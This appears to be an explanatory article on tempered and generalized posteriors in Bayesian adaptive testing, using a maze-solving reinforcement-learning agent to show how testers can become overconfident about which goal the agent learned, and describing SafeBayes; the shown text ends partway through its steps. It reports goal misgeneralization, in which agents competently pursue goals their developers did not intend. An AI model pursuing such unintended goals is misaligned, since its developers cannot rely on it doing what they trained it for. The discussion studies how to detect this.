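# Tempered and generalized posteriors in adaptive testing of an agent's goals

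## Inferring a goal from chosen tests when no candidate is right

Tempered and generalized posteriors are beliefs that result from a weakened or altered form of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities from evidence. Statisticians use them when they suspect that none of their hypotheses is quite true. A tester trying to find out what goal an AI agent has learned is often in that position. The tester lists possible goals, puts the agent in situations where those goals would lead to different behavior, and revises the odds of each goal after seeing what the agent does. This works very well if the agent's real pattern of behavior is on the list, but if it is missing, the tester can become almost certain of a goal the agent does not have and stop testing at that point.

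Developers need such tests because reinforcement learning rewards an agent for success at a task, and several different goals may earn the same reward in training. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which the agent remains competent but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Both "get the coin" and "get to that spot" fit the agent's behavior in training, so testers have to build cases in which the two goals lead to different actions.

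### A maze agent with two candidate goals

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that an earlier team had trained to find a piece of cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. In the tests, it could be anywhere. Mini and colleagues ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They kept only the runs where the cheese was outside that block and the maze had a "decision square", where the agent had to choose between diverging paths to the cheese and the top-right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 runs.

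So the agent followed neither goal consistently, but its choice did depend on the layout of the maze. A simple statistical model using three distances, such as the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, predicted the choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was near. Mini and colleagues concluded that the agent had "multiple, context-dependent goals".

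*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the idea of such a maze to Hubinger in 2019, and mazes of this kind are still used. Newer work also suggests that mixed behavior is not limited to one network. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 small maze agents to seek objects of a given color and shape, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. They then put every agent in mazes with two objects, with 100 runs for each of 276 pairs, and counted which object it reached first. The preferences were graded. A model with one score per object, in which the difference between two scores set the probability of choosing one over the other, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Values from the first stage of training also survived the second, even when the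 second target lacked the valued features. These agents are deliberately simple, but the results make it hard to assume that a trained agent consistently pursues one goal.

In a simplified version of the cheese agent example, the tester considers two candidate goals, "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner". Each candidate must assign a probability to each thing the agent might do in each test. At a decision square, the probability that the agent takes the cheese path is 0.8 under "reach the cheese" and 0.2 under "reach the corner". Both candidates leave a probability of 0.2 for slips, because otherwise a single detour would permanently rule a candidate out.

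### Updating the odds and choosing the next test

Before any test the tester holds a prior, a probability for each candidate, here one half each. The probability that a candidate gave to the behavior the tester then observes is that candidate's likelihood. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the updated belief. For two candidates it is simplest to write it with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood of "cheese" ÷ likelihood of "corner")

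If the agent takes the cheese path, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so the odds on "reach the cheese" rise fourfold. If it heads for the corner, they fall by the same factor. The posterior then becomes the prior for the next test. After n₁ cheese answers and n₀ corner answers, the odds are 4 to the power n₁ − n₀, so they depend only on the difference between the two counts.

An adaptive tester also chooses each test by how much it expects to learn from the result, usually measured as expected information gain. This is calculated using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q, the divergence of P from Q is the sum, over all outcomes, of P × log₂(P/Q), in bits. It is zero when the two are the same. For each possible answer to a test, the tester calculates the posterior and its divergence from the current belief.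 It then averages these divergences, weighting each by the answer's probability under the current belief.

In the example, the tester at even odds expects each answer with probability one half. Either answer would move the belief from 50:50 to 80:20, a divergence of 0.28 bits, so the test is worth 0.28 bits. A maze in which the candidates gave the cheese path probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would be worth only 0.03 bits. If the cheese were in the corner itself, the candidates would agree and the test would be worth nothing. Mini and colleagues excluded such mazes for much the same reason.

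Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, describe the procedure as a loop in which the experimenter chooses the test with the largest expected information gain, runs it, updates the belief, and chooses again. The loop usually needs fewer tests than a plan fixed in advance, because each choice draws on the earlier answers.

### What Bayes' rule finds when the truth is not on the list

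All of this assumes that one of the candidate goals is right. Misspecification means that none of them gives the true probabilities of the agent's behavior. For example, the agent might take the cheese path 60% of the time when the tester has allowed only for 80% and 20%.

The candidates can still differ in how badly they fit, and the natural measure of this is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a candidate gave to what happened. If a candidate gave the observed answer a probability of 0.8, its loss is 0.32 bits; if it gave 0.2, its loss is 2.32 bits. Against the 60% agent, the average loss per test is 1.12 bits for "reach the cheese" and 1.52 for "reach the corner". Predicting with the true 60% would still give an average loss of 0.97 bits, because the agent is unpredictable. The excess over that minimum, 0.15 bits for "reach the cheese" and 0.55 for "reach the corner",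 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the true probabilities from the candidate's.

The best-fitting goal, which statisticians call pseudo-true, is the candidate with the smallest average log loss on the tests run. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) defines the best-fitting model by an average over a stated distribution of tests, so the best-fitting goal can change if the tests do.

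Standard Bayesian updating tends towards this candidate in the long run, a result that Huggins and Miller (2020) credit to Berk (1966) in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*. In the maze example, the logarithm of the odds grows on average by the gap between the two log losses, which is 0.40 bits per test for the 60% agent. Fifty tests produce about 30 cheese answers and 20 corner answers. Each surplus cheese answer multiplies the odds by 4, so a surplus of ten multiplies them by 4 to the tenth power, or 1,048,576. The tester is then about a million to one in favor of "reach the cheese" and expects the agent to head for the corner in one maze out of five, but the agent will do so in two out of five.

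### Near-certainty from a coin flip

That tester at least backs the better of two bad candidates. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) uses the same two probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, to show what happens when neither candidate is better. Suppose the agent takes the cheese path exactly half the time. Both candidates then lose an average of 1.32 bits per test, so more data gives no reason to favor either, and a sensible belief would stay near 50:50.

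It does not stay there, because the surplus of cheese over corner answers is a random walk that moves one step up or down per test, and its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of tests. After 100 tests, the probability of a surplus of at least ten in either direction is 0.37. A surplus that large gives the tester odds of at least a million to one in favor of one of two equally wrong goals. The chance that the tester is more than 99% sure of one of them is about 76%.

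More data makes the problem worse. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) considered a milder pair of candidates, a coin that lands heads 40% of the time and one that lands heads 60%, when the real coin is fair. The posterior lies between 1% and 99% in only 27% of cases after a thousand tosses, and in fewer than 1% after a million. Huggins and Miller prove more generally that when two candidates fit equally badly, the posterior on the first does not settle at one half, as one might hope, but goes to 0 or 1 as the data grow, each with probability one half.

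An exact tie is rare in practice, but a near-tie causes similar problems. When Yang and Zhu replaced the 40% coin with a 42% coin, which is slightly less wrong, the worse candidate still received more than 99% of the belief in 14.8% of the thousand-toss data sets. They write that the method "may become overconfident before it becomes reliable". *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich et al., 2020) documents similar overconfidence in real analyses from macroeconomics and neuroscience, where almost all the probability goes to one model although other measures of fit show no large difference.

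This happens because Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with each other. Take a run of 55 cheese answers and 45 corner answers. Under "reach the cheese", the tester should have seen about 80 cheese answers, with a standard deviation of four, so 55 is more than six standard deviations too low. The data are overwhelming evidence against both candidates, but the posterior reflects only that "reach the corner" fits even worse. As Rainforth and colleagues put it, the Bayesian approach captures uncertainty within the model but not about whether the model itself is correct. A separate check of fit would catch the problem here, but the tester would see no reason in the odds to run one.

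Adding a third candidate, "takes either path half the time", works for the two coins, and Grünwald and van Ommen note that the trouble disappears if the tester allows every probability between 0.2 and 0.8. This does not extend easily to richer behavior because, they explain, the set of candidates would in general have to contain every mixture of its members, which soon becomes impractical. The maze agent's mixture also changed with the distances in each maze, and in some mazes the agent went to neither the cheese nor the corner. A tester who could describe all of this in advance would already know most of what the tests are meant to find out.

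### Why choosing the tests makes it worse

So far the number of tests has been fixed. An adaptive tester also decides whether another test is worth running, and it bases that decision on the same overconfident belief.

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) also gives expected information gain in a second form, as the entropy of the current belief minus its average entropy after the test. Entropy measures how undecided a belief is. For two candidates, it is one bit at even odds and falls to zero at certainty. Since entropy can never be negative, no test can remove more of it, on average, than the belief now has. At odds of a million to one, that limit is about 0.00002 bits, even for an imaginary test that revealed the right candidate outright. One more run at a decision square then has an expected gain of about a millionth of a bit, compared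 with 0.28 bits for the first run.

If tests use any resources, the tester now stops. Methods for deciding when to stop, such as those in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025), weigh the information expected from further tests against the resources needed to obtain it. Stopping is sensible if the list of candidates includes the right goal, but otherwise the tester's estimate of what remains to be learned is wrong.

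The maze example shows how much this matters. Suppose the tester stops as soon as the odds reach a million to one either way, which happens at the first surplus of ten. Standard results on random walks then give the following.

| Agent's real rate of taking the cheese path | Average number of tests before stopping | Chance of settling on "reach the corner" |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (the candidate is right) | 17 | about 1 in a million |
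| 60% | 48 | 1.7% |
| 50% | 100 | 50% |

In the first row, the tester's actual error rate matches the claimed rate of one in a million. For the 60% agent, the chance of ending on the worse-fitting goal is about 17,000 times what the tester believes. For the 50% agent, every series of tests eventually ends in near-certainty, because a random walk of this kind always reaches one of the two limits. With a fixed 100 tests, 37% of series ended that way. A tester who stops at a limit accepts whichever candidate happens to be ahead, but one who kept going would at some point see the odds swing back. Huggins and Miller describe posteriors that move between values near 1 and values near 0 without end.

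A wrong model also worsens the choice of tests. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) describes a "double impact", because an adaptive tester uses the model both to select data and to interpret them. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated search for two hidden signal sources. With a correct model, the chosen measurements cluster around the sources. When some readings are corrupt and the model doesn't account for this, the search explores poorly and finds neither source.

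Rainforth and colleagues warn that an adaptive procedure can get stuck on near-identical tests. In their extreme example, fitting a straight line, the most informative measurements always lie at the two ends of the range. This is efficient if the relation is a line, but if it is a curve, the tester never measures the middle, where the error would show. A tester of the maze agent runs a similar risk by returning to whichever kind of maze separates "cheese" from "corner" most sharply. The expected gain counts only shifts in probability between the two candidates on the list, so a maze scores no higher for being able to reveal a third pattern of behavior.

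When the model is wrong, the error from adaptive testing depends partly on how much weight the tester gives each observation. Sloman and colleagues simulated adaptive testing with models that were wrong to different degrees, in linear regression and in an experiment on learning preferences. Estimates from adaptively chosen data strayed further from the best-fitting ones when the model was worse, and strayed less when the model assumed noisier observations. Assuming more noise makes each observation count for less, and a power posterior does something similar by raising the likelihood to a power below 1.

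## Power posteriors: giving each observation less weight

A power posterior is the belief a tester reaches by raising every candidate's likelihood to a power η before applying Bayes' rule. At η = 1 this is the standard posterior. At η = 0 the tester ignores the data and keeps the prior. Statisticians usually pick a value in between, and they also call the result a tempered, fractional or α-posterior. For two candidate goals the rule is:

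posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood of "cheese" ÷ likelihood of "corner")^η

Taking logarithms turns the power into a multiplier:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + η × log likelihood ratio

A power posterior reduces the weight of the evidence but not of the prior. If a tester starts at even odds, the log prior odds are zero, so the log-odds after testing are η times what Bayes' rule would give.

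With η = 0.29 (0.2925 before rounding), a cheese answer multiplies the odds by 4^0.2925, or 1.5, instead of by 4. For the 60% agent, the typical surplus of ten cheese answers after fifty tests gives odds of 1.5^10, or about 58 to one, instead of about a million to one. The tester is then 98% sure of "reach the cheese" instead of 99.9999%. For this agent, 0.29 is also the largest safe power, meaning the highest at which the tempered likelihood ratio of "corner" to "cheese" averages at most 1.

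### Fifty tests that count as fifteen

Log-likelihoods add up over independent tests, so multiplying the total by η is the same as multiplying every count by η. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, therefore interpret the power as an adjustment to the sample size, so that n observations count as ηn. At η = 0.29, fifty tests count as about fifteen.

Running fifty tests and tempering them is still much better than running fifteen. Tempering lowers the tester's confidence, but the tempered odds still depend on all fifty answers, so they keep the evidence about which goal fits better. For the 60% agent, the worse-fitting goal is ahead only about 6% of the time after fifty tests, compared with 21% after fifteen.

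The same thing happens when the unknown is a number rather than a choice between two goals. Suppose the tester instead estimates how often the agent takes the cheese path, starting from a flat prior between 0 and 1. After 60 cheese answers in 100 tests, the standard posterior is centered at about 60%, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. At η = 0.29, the 60 cheese answers count as 17.5 and the other 40 as 11.7, so the center hardly moves but the standard deviation grows to about nine points. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) gives the general rule that, for large samples under regularity conditions, a fixed power leaves the posterior's center where it was and divides its variance by the power.

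Whether the wider posterior is also better calibrated depends on whether the model is wrong, and how. Statisticians judge calibration by coverage, the share of repeated experiments in which a 95% interval contains the best-fitting value. If the model is right, the standard posterior already has the correct coverage in large samples, and tempering makes the intervals too wide. For example, *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for sparse generalized linear models* (2026) reports the stated coverage at power 1 and intervals that are too wide at every fixed power below 1. At η = 0.29, a 95% interval becomes 1.85 times as wide and covers the value more than 99.9% of the time.

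Tempering exactly corrects the coverage when the model counts the same evidence several times. Suppose the maze agent always makes the same choice in the same maze, and the tester runs each maze four times but treats the runs as independent. Each choice then enters the likelihood four times, and raising the likelihood to the power of one quarter undoes this. In general, the formulas of Ray and colleagues compare the spread of the posterior, which the tester can scale with the power, to the actual variation of the estimate from one data set to the next. Some power makes the two match when there is only one unknown number. With several unknowns, the model may be overconfident about one and roughly right about another, and no single power gives both the right spread.

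Other papers therefore adjust the intervals directly. L'Huillier, Travis and colleagues (2023), in *Semiparametric Inference Using Fractional Posteriors*, found that intervals from power posteriors can be reliable but are wider than necessary, and proposed shifting and rescaling them. *Laplace Approximations for Mixed-Effects and Gaussian Process Quantile Regression* (2026) replaces the posterior variance with an estimate of the actual variation, because choosing a power reliably from the data proved difficult.

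### What a fixed power leaves unchanged

Raising two positive numbers to the same positive power never changes which is larger, so with an even prior, tempering ranks the candidates in the same order as Bayes' rule. With an uneven prior, tempering can delay the point at which the data overturn the prior's ranking. If the tester starts at ten to one in favor of "reach the corner" and sees a surplus of three cheese answers, the standard posterior favors the cheese by 6.4 to one, while the tempered posterior still favors the corner by about three to one. With enough data, both posteriors settle on the best-fitting goal.

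Both also end up certain of it. For the 60% agent, the log odds grow by 0.12 bits per test instead of 0.40, so the tempered tester needs about 170 tests instead of 50 to reach odds of a million to one. For the agent that takes each path half the time, tempering delays near-certainty by more but doesn't prevent it. The chance that the tester is more than 99% sure of one of the goals after 100 tests falls from 76% to 27%, but it rises to 73% after 1,000 tests and 91% after 10,000. The surplus here grows only with the square root of the number of tests, so the tempered tester needs about 1/η², or twelve, times as many tests to become equally overconfident, compared with 1/η, or 3.4, times as many when one goal fits better.

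Giving each observation less weight also leaves the target of the inference unchanged, and that target may not be what the tester wants to know. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) point out in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* that the best-fitting value of a wrong economic model often differs from the quantity of economic interest. In the class of problems they study, small changes to the prior can even stop the belief from converging on the best-fitting value. Similarly, "reach the cheese" may better describe the agent's behavior in one set of mazes without being the goal that guides it in others.

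A likelihood of zero stays zero when raised to any positive power, so without the allowance for slips, a single detour would still eliminate a candidate. With the 60% agent, there would be a 91% chance that both candidates would be eliminated within five runs, leaving the tester with no posterior.

A power posterior reduces the effect of very small probabilities. If one candidate gives an act a probability of one in a million and another treats it as almost certain, observing the act shifts the odds between them by a factor of a million under the standard posterior, but by a factor of about 55 under the power posterior at η = 0.29. A probability of zero stays zero when raised to any positive power, so the tester still has to give every possible act some probability under every candidate, or else score the candidates by a loss with an upper limit, as some Gibbs posteriors do.

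### Beliefs change much more than predictions

The tester predicts the next run by averaging the candidates' predictions, weighted by the current belief in each candidate. The predicted probability of the cheese path is 80% when the odds favor "reach the cheese" by a million to one, and 79% when they favor it by 58 to one. Tempering has reduced the odds by a factor of 18,000 but moved the prediction by only one percentage point, leaving it well above the agent's true rate of 60%.

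McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) show in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that this is typical. They simulated 1,000 data sets from a normal distribution with an unknown mean, at sample sizes from 2 to 1,000, and varied the power from 0.01 to 100. For each power, they measured the distance between the resulting prediction and the true distribution. Above a threshold that seemed to shrink as one over the square root of the sample size, raising the power barely changed this distance. They also proved that, as the data grow, predictions at any fixed power come arbitrarily close to those of the single best estimate, which do not depend on the power. The proof does not require a correct model, and the pattern was the same in a deliberately misspecified regression with only fifty observations.

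A tester therefore cannot find a good power by comparing predictions, since a wide range of powers predicts equally well. This result requires the posterior to concentrate around one best value, which rules out the case of two equally bad goals. In that case the standard posterior moves between predicting 80% and 20%, while a strongly tempered one stays closer to the true 50%. McLatchie and colleagues also leave open whether the result holds for some hierarchical models and for neural networks.

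Tempering is more useful for identifying the goal than for forecasting, where it may hardly be worth the trouble. A tester who wants to identify the goal reports the odds and uses them to decide whether to continue testing. At odds of 58 to one, the belief has an entropy of 0.12 bits, so another test can still appear worthwhile, whereas at a million to one the entropy is only 0.00002 bits.

### A power that shrinks as tests accumulate

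To stop the belief from becoming certain, the tester can lower the power as the number of tests grows. Miller and Dunson derive such a rule by changing what the tester conditions on. Bayes' rule assumes that some candidate produced exactly the data observed. They assume instead that a candidate produced some ideal data, and that the observed data are a slightly distorted version, within some distance of the ideal. They measure this distance by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Since the tester seldom knows the size of the distortion, they give it an exponential distribution with mean 1/c (they write α for c). The resulting belief, which they call a coarsened posterior, is approximately a power posterior with

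η = 1 ÷ (1 + n/c)

The n tests then count as n ÷ (1 + n/c) tests. This number is close to n when n is small, and it never exceeds c.

For the maze tester, the divergence between the 60% agent and "reach the cheese" is 0.15 bits, or 0.105 in the natural logarithms the formula uses. A tester who expects a misfit about that large would set c to 1/0.105, or about 10. After fifty tests the power is one sixth, and a surplus of ten gives odds of about 10 to 1. If the agent keeps taking the cheese path 60% of the time, the odds approach 16 to 1 and stay there. If it takes each path half the time, the odds move back towards even, because the rule divides the surplus by the number of tests, which grows faster.

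In an exact tie, the belief stays near even odds if the power falls faster than 1/√n. When one candidate fits better, the power has to fall at least as fast as 1/n to keep the belief from settling on that candidate. Ray and colleagues prove a matching result for models with continuous parameters. They show that the posterior still narrows to a point if the power shrinks more slowly than 1/n. In the standard family of models they examine, a power proportional to 1/n leaves the posterior with some width.

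Miller and Dunson tested the idea on coin tosses. They compared the hypothesis that the coin is fair with the hypothesis that its rate of heads could be anything between 0 and 1, and chose c = 1,250 to tolerate errors of about two percentage points. When contaminated data made a fair coin appear to land heads 51% of the time, the standard posterior eventually rejected the fair coin. The coarsened posterior did not, and by their formula the probability it gives to the fair coin settles near 96%. When the apparent rate was 56%, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened posterior also rejected the fair coin.

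Another of their simulations is closer to the problem of listing goals. The data came from two groups whose shapes did not quite match the model's, and the task was to infer the number of groups. As data accumulated, the standard posterior favored more and more groups because the extra groups helped fit the odd shapes, while the coarsened posterior settled on two. If a tester's list includes increasingly elaborate goals, Bayes' rule might similarly favor the more elaborate ones as data accumulates, because small irregularities in behavior would count as evidence for additional goals.

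The main disadvantage, as Miller and Dunson acknowledge, is that the belief can remain vaguer than it should if the model is better than expected. With c = 10, the odds for an agent that really follows "reach the cheese", slips included, never rise above about 4,096 to one. In sequential testing, each new test also lowers the power on all earlier answers, so the tester has to recompute the belief from the full record instead of updating the latest posterior. If the formula counts every run, fifty more runs in mazes where both candidates make the same prediction would reduce odds of 10 to one to about 3.5 to one, even though those runs are uninformative.

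### Scoring the averaged prediction

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, change the objective instead of the power. They start from a known fact about Bayes' rule: the standard posterior is the set of weights on the candidates that minimizes

(weighted average of the candidates' log losses) + (divergence of the weights from the prior) ÷ n

Here the log loss is the average per observation, in natural logarithms. As n grows, the second term fades, and the cheapest way to reduce an average of losses is to put all the weight on the candidate with the smallest one. The predictively oriented posterior minimizes

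(log loss of the candidates' weighted average prediction) + (divergence of the weights from the prior) ÷ λ

where λ plays the part of a learning rate and grows with n. A mixture of candidates can predict better than any one of them, so the best weights may remain spread out however much data there is.

In the maze example, putting weight q on "reach the cheese" gives an averaged prediction of 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) for the cheese path. This equals the 60% agent's true rate when q is two thirds. Putting all the weight on "reach the cheese" gives a log loss of 1.12 bits per test, while the two-thirds mixture gives the minimum, 0.97. With λ = n, the weight is already about 66% after 30 cheese answers in 50 tests. The following table compares the methods' results in the limit of unlimited tests.

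| Agent's real rate of taking the cheese path | Fixed power above 0 | Coarsened posterior, c = 10 | Predictively oriented posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | certain of "cheese" | about 65,500 to 1 for "cheese" | certain of "cheese" |
| 80% (the candidate is right) | certain of "cheese" | about 4,100 to 1 for "cheese" | certain of "cheese" |
| 60% | certain of "cheese" | 16 to 1 for "cheese" | 2 to 1 for "cheese" |
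| 50% | swings between near-certainties | even | even |

At 60% and 50%, the true behavior is a mixture of the two candidates, a case McLatchie and colleagues call convex recovery. They prove that their posterior's predictions then approach the truth as data accumulate. More generally, their method eventually predicts better than a standard posterior whenever some mixture beats the best single candidate. Neither candidate is right about the 90% agent, but mixing in "reach the corner" would only make the predictions worse, so the belief becomes certain and gives no sign of misspecification.

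In one experiment by McLatchie and colleagues, the correct label was always 0 in one quadrant of a square, always 1 in the opposite quadrant, and decided by a coin flip in the other two. Given 1,000 points, the standard posterior for a logistic regression concentrated on a single dividing line, while the predictively oriented posterior spread across several and recovered the coin-flip regions. The researchers also analyzed 5,988 putts by professional golfers, using a model in which only distance affected success. The standard posterior concentrated on one effect of distance. The predictively oriented posterior had two peaks, which they suggest could correspond to two groups of golfers. A similar pair of peaks for a maze agent would give the tester a reason to look for conditions under which the agent's behavior changes.

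A weight of two thirds on "reach the cheese" is that candidate's share of the mixture that predicts best, not the probability that reaching the cheese is the agent's real goal. An agent that picks a goal at random in each maze could produce this weight, and so could an agent that always follows one rule based on distance. The tester has to run further tests to tell these agents apart.

The tester also has no simple rule for updating the old belief with one new answer. With two candidates, the tester can minimize the formula again, but for models with many parameters this takes a lot of computation. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) makes it easier with an approximation that uses several copies of the parameters at once. The approximation runs on standard sampling software, and its error shrinks as the number of copies grows.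 The theory also assumes independent data. The 2025 experiments include one success with house prices in neighboring districts, which are not independent, but an adaptive tester creates a different kind of dependence by choosing tests based on earlier answers.

### Annealing and cold posteriors

Statisticians also raise likelihoods to powers purely to make calculations easier. A sampling algorithm can get stuck near one peak of a posterior, and a power below 1 flattens the peaks so that the algorithm can move between them. In annealing, the algorithm starts at a low power and works up to 1, so the final answer is the standard posterior, with all its overconfidence. A power posterior used for misspecified models keeps the lower power in the final answer.

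Deep learning researchers often use powers above 1, which give each observation more weight. They raise the posterior to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature, so a "cold" posterior with T = 0.5 has a power of 2. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) reported that deep networks predict significantly better with temperatures below 1. Cold posteriors usually apply the power to the prior as well as the likelihood, as *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) explains, whereas power posteriors apply it only to the likelihood.

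Researchers still disagree about what causes the effect. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) attributed it largely to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the same images. Cheng and colleagues found the effect without augmentation in three image-classification benchmarks, but its strength depended heavily on the method used to approximate the posterior. The effect was strong for one common family of approximations and varied for another. The choice among four simple priors made little difference.

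These results concern beliefs about a network's weights, which researchers judged mainly by how well they predicted, so they do not justify raising the power when inferring an agent's goal. They do show that misspecification alone does not determine whether to raise or lower the power. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that misspecification favors a cold posterior only when the standard posterior underfits, meaning that it follows the data too loosely. The maze tester's belief instead follows the data too closely.

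## SafeBayes and the largest safe power

SafeBayes is an algorithm that chooses the power of a posterior from the data. Peter Grünwald proposed it in 2012, and he and van Ommen later tested it on regression problems. It is based on the idea that under misspecification, when none of the candidates is true, Bayes' rule starts to go wrong if a blend of candidates can predict better than the best single one. The same idea gives a largest safe power, up to which the posterior behaves as if the truth were among the candidates.

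### When a blend predicts better than any candidate

For the 60% agent, a blend of two thirds "reach the cheese" and one third "reach the corner" predicts better than either goal alone. Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification "bad" when some blend of candidates predicts better than the best single candidate, and "benign" when none does. The 90% agent's misspecification is benign. If a list contains every blend of its members, any misspecification is benign.

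Blends matter because Bayes' rule guarantees little beyond good blended predictions. If a tester starts at even odds between two candidate goals, the probability the tester assigns to a whole series of answers is the average of the two candidates' probabilities, so it is at least half the probability under "reach the cheese". Halving a probability adds one bit of log loss, so the tester's total log loss is never more than one bit above that of "reach the cheese", however many tests there are. A posterior can stay within this limit by settling on the best-fitting goal. With a longer list of candidates, it can also spread its weight over poor ones whose blend happens to predict well, and the tester then forecasts well while believing mostly in goals that fit badly.

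Grünwald and van Ommen use the term hypercompression for cases where the blended predictions have a smaller total log loss on the data than the best candidate. The name comes from data compression, where log loss is the number of bits needed to store the answers. With two goals, hypercompression occurs exactly when the worse goal is ahead, which for the 60% agent is about 6% of cases after fifty tests. It can last much longer with many candidates, because at least one poor candidate is more likely to have fitted the data well by luck. Grünwald and van Ommen cite an earlier classification example by Grünwald and Langford, with an infinite list of candidates, where the posterior keeps most of its weight on bad candidates forever, although the ones it favors keep changing.

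### The condition for a safe power

A power η is safe if, for every candidate goal g on the list,

E[(probability under g ÷ probability under the best-fitting goal)^η] ≤ 1

Here E is the average over what the agent actually does. The condition means that no rival's tempered likelihood ratio to the best-fitting goal grows on average. Statisticians call it the strong central condition.

In the maze example, suppose the agent takes the cheese path with probability p, above one half. The ratio of "corner" to "cheese" is 1/4 after a cheese answer and 4 after a corner answer, so the condition is

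p × 4^(−η) + (1 − p) × 4^η ≤ 1

Writing x for 4^η and multiplying by x gives (1 − p)x² − x + p ≤ 0. The left side factors into (x − 1) × ((1 − p)x − p), which is zero or negative when x lies between 1 and p/(1 − p). The largest safe power is therefore

ln(p/(1 − p)) ÷ ln(0.8/0.2)

For the 60% agent this is ln(1.5) ÷ ln(4), or 0.2925.

| Agent's real rate of taking the cheese path | Largest safe power | Misspecification |
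|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.58 | benign |
| 80% | 1 | none |
| 70% | 0.61 | bad |
| 60% | 0.29 | bad |
| 55% | 0.14 | bad |
| 51% | 0.03 | bad |
| 50% | 0 | bad |

At full power, the likelihood ratio in favor of the worse goal grows on average by a factor of 0.6 ÷ 4 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.75 per test for the 60% agent. After fifty tests its expected value is about 1.4 trillion, even though a typical series leaves it near one in a million. Almost all of that expected value comes from rare series in which a large majority of tests favor the worse goal.

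The last two columns of the table agree because bad misspecification and a largest safe power below 1 are equivalent. If the condition holds at power 1, each candidate's likelihood ratio to the best-fitting goal averages at most 1, and so does the ratio of any blend. Since the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, a blend's expected saving in log loss is at most log(1) = 0. If instead some rival's ratio averages more than 1, mixing a small enough share of that rival into the best-fitting goal improves the prediction. Grünwald and Mehta (2016), in *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions*, note that the condition holds at power 1 if the model is correct or contains all its blends, and that for wrong models the critical power can lie on either side of 1.

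### From a predicted 80% to the true 60%

Tempering at the largest safe power gives the tester the right prediction as well as smaller odds. Raise the two probabilities under "reach the cheese", 0.8 and 0.2, to the power 0.2925 and rescale them to add up to one:

0.8^η ÷ (0.8^η + 0.2^η) = 1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 1) = 0.6

The candidate that predicted 80% now predicts 60%, and "reach the corner" changes from 20% to 40%. The rescaling divides both candidates' probabilities by the same number, so it doesn't change the odds between them. The tempered odds are therefore the ones an ordinary Bayesian would reach by comparing a 60% agent with a 40% agent, and 60% is the agent's true rate.

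The tempered odds therefore match the actual error rate. Odds of 58 to one imply a 1.7% chance of being wrong, and a tester who stops at a surplus of ten with the 60% agent does settle on the worse goal 1.7% of the time.

Grünwald and van Ommen show that the same reinterpretation works for any list of candidates. For each candidate, they take the ratio of its probability for an answer to the best-fitting candidate's, raise it to the chosen power, and multiply the answer's true probability by the result. For the best-fitting candidate the ratio is 1, so its reweighted probabilities are the true ones. For the others, the reweighted probabilities add up to at most one exactly when the power is safe. If they add up to less than one, the remainder goes to an imaginary answer that never occurs. At a power of 0.2, for example, "reach the corner" gives about 45% to the cheese path, 53% to the corner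 path and 2% to the imaginary answer. The power posterior is then a standard posterior for a correct model, and the usual convergence theorems apply to it.

Using a power below the largest safe one keeps this protection but slows learning. In Grünwald and Mehta's bounds, the error is roughly proportional to 1/(ηn), so halving the power doubles the number of observations needed for the same guarantee. Their bounds also contain a constant that is at most 1 when the power is no more than half the largest safe power, but grows without limit as the power approaches that value from below. This makes a power somewhat below the largest safe one easier to defend than the largest safe power itself.

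The formula is hard to use because it contains p, the agent's real rate, which the tester doesn't know. In the maze example, a tester who knew p could put it on the list and wouldn't need to temper at all.

### How SafeBayes chooses a power

SafeBayes tries to find a suitable power from the data alone, by checking how well each power would have worked so far. It has five steps:

1. Fix a grid of powers. Grünwald and van Ommen used 25 values from 1 down to 1/256, each about 0.79 times the one before.
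2. For each power, go through the observations in order. Before each one, calculate the power posterior from the earlier observations only.
3. Calculate the log loss of every candidate on the new observation, and average these losses using the posterior as weights.
4. Add up the averaged losses over all observations.
5. Choose the power with the smallest sum, or the largest such power if several tie.

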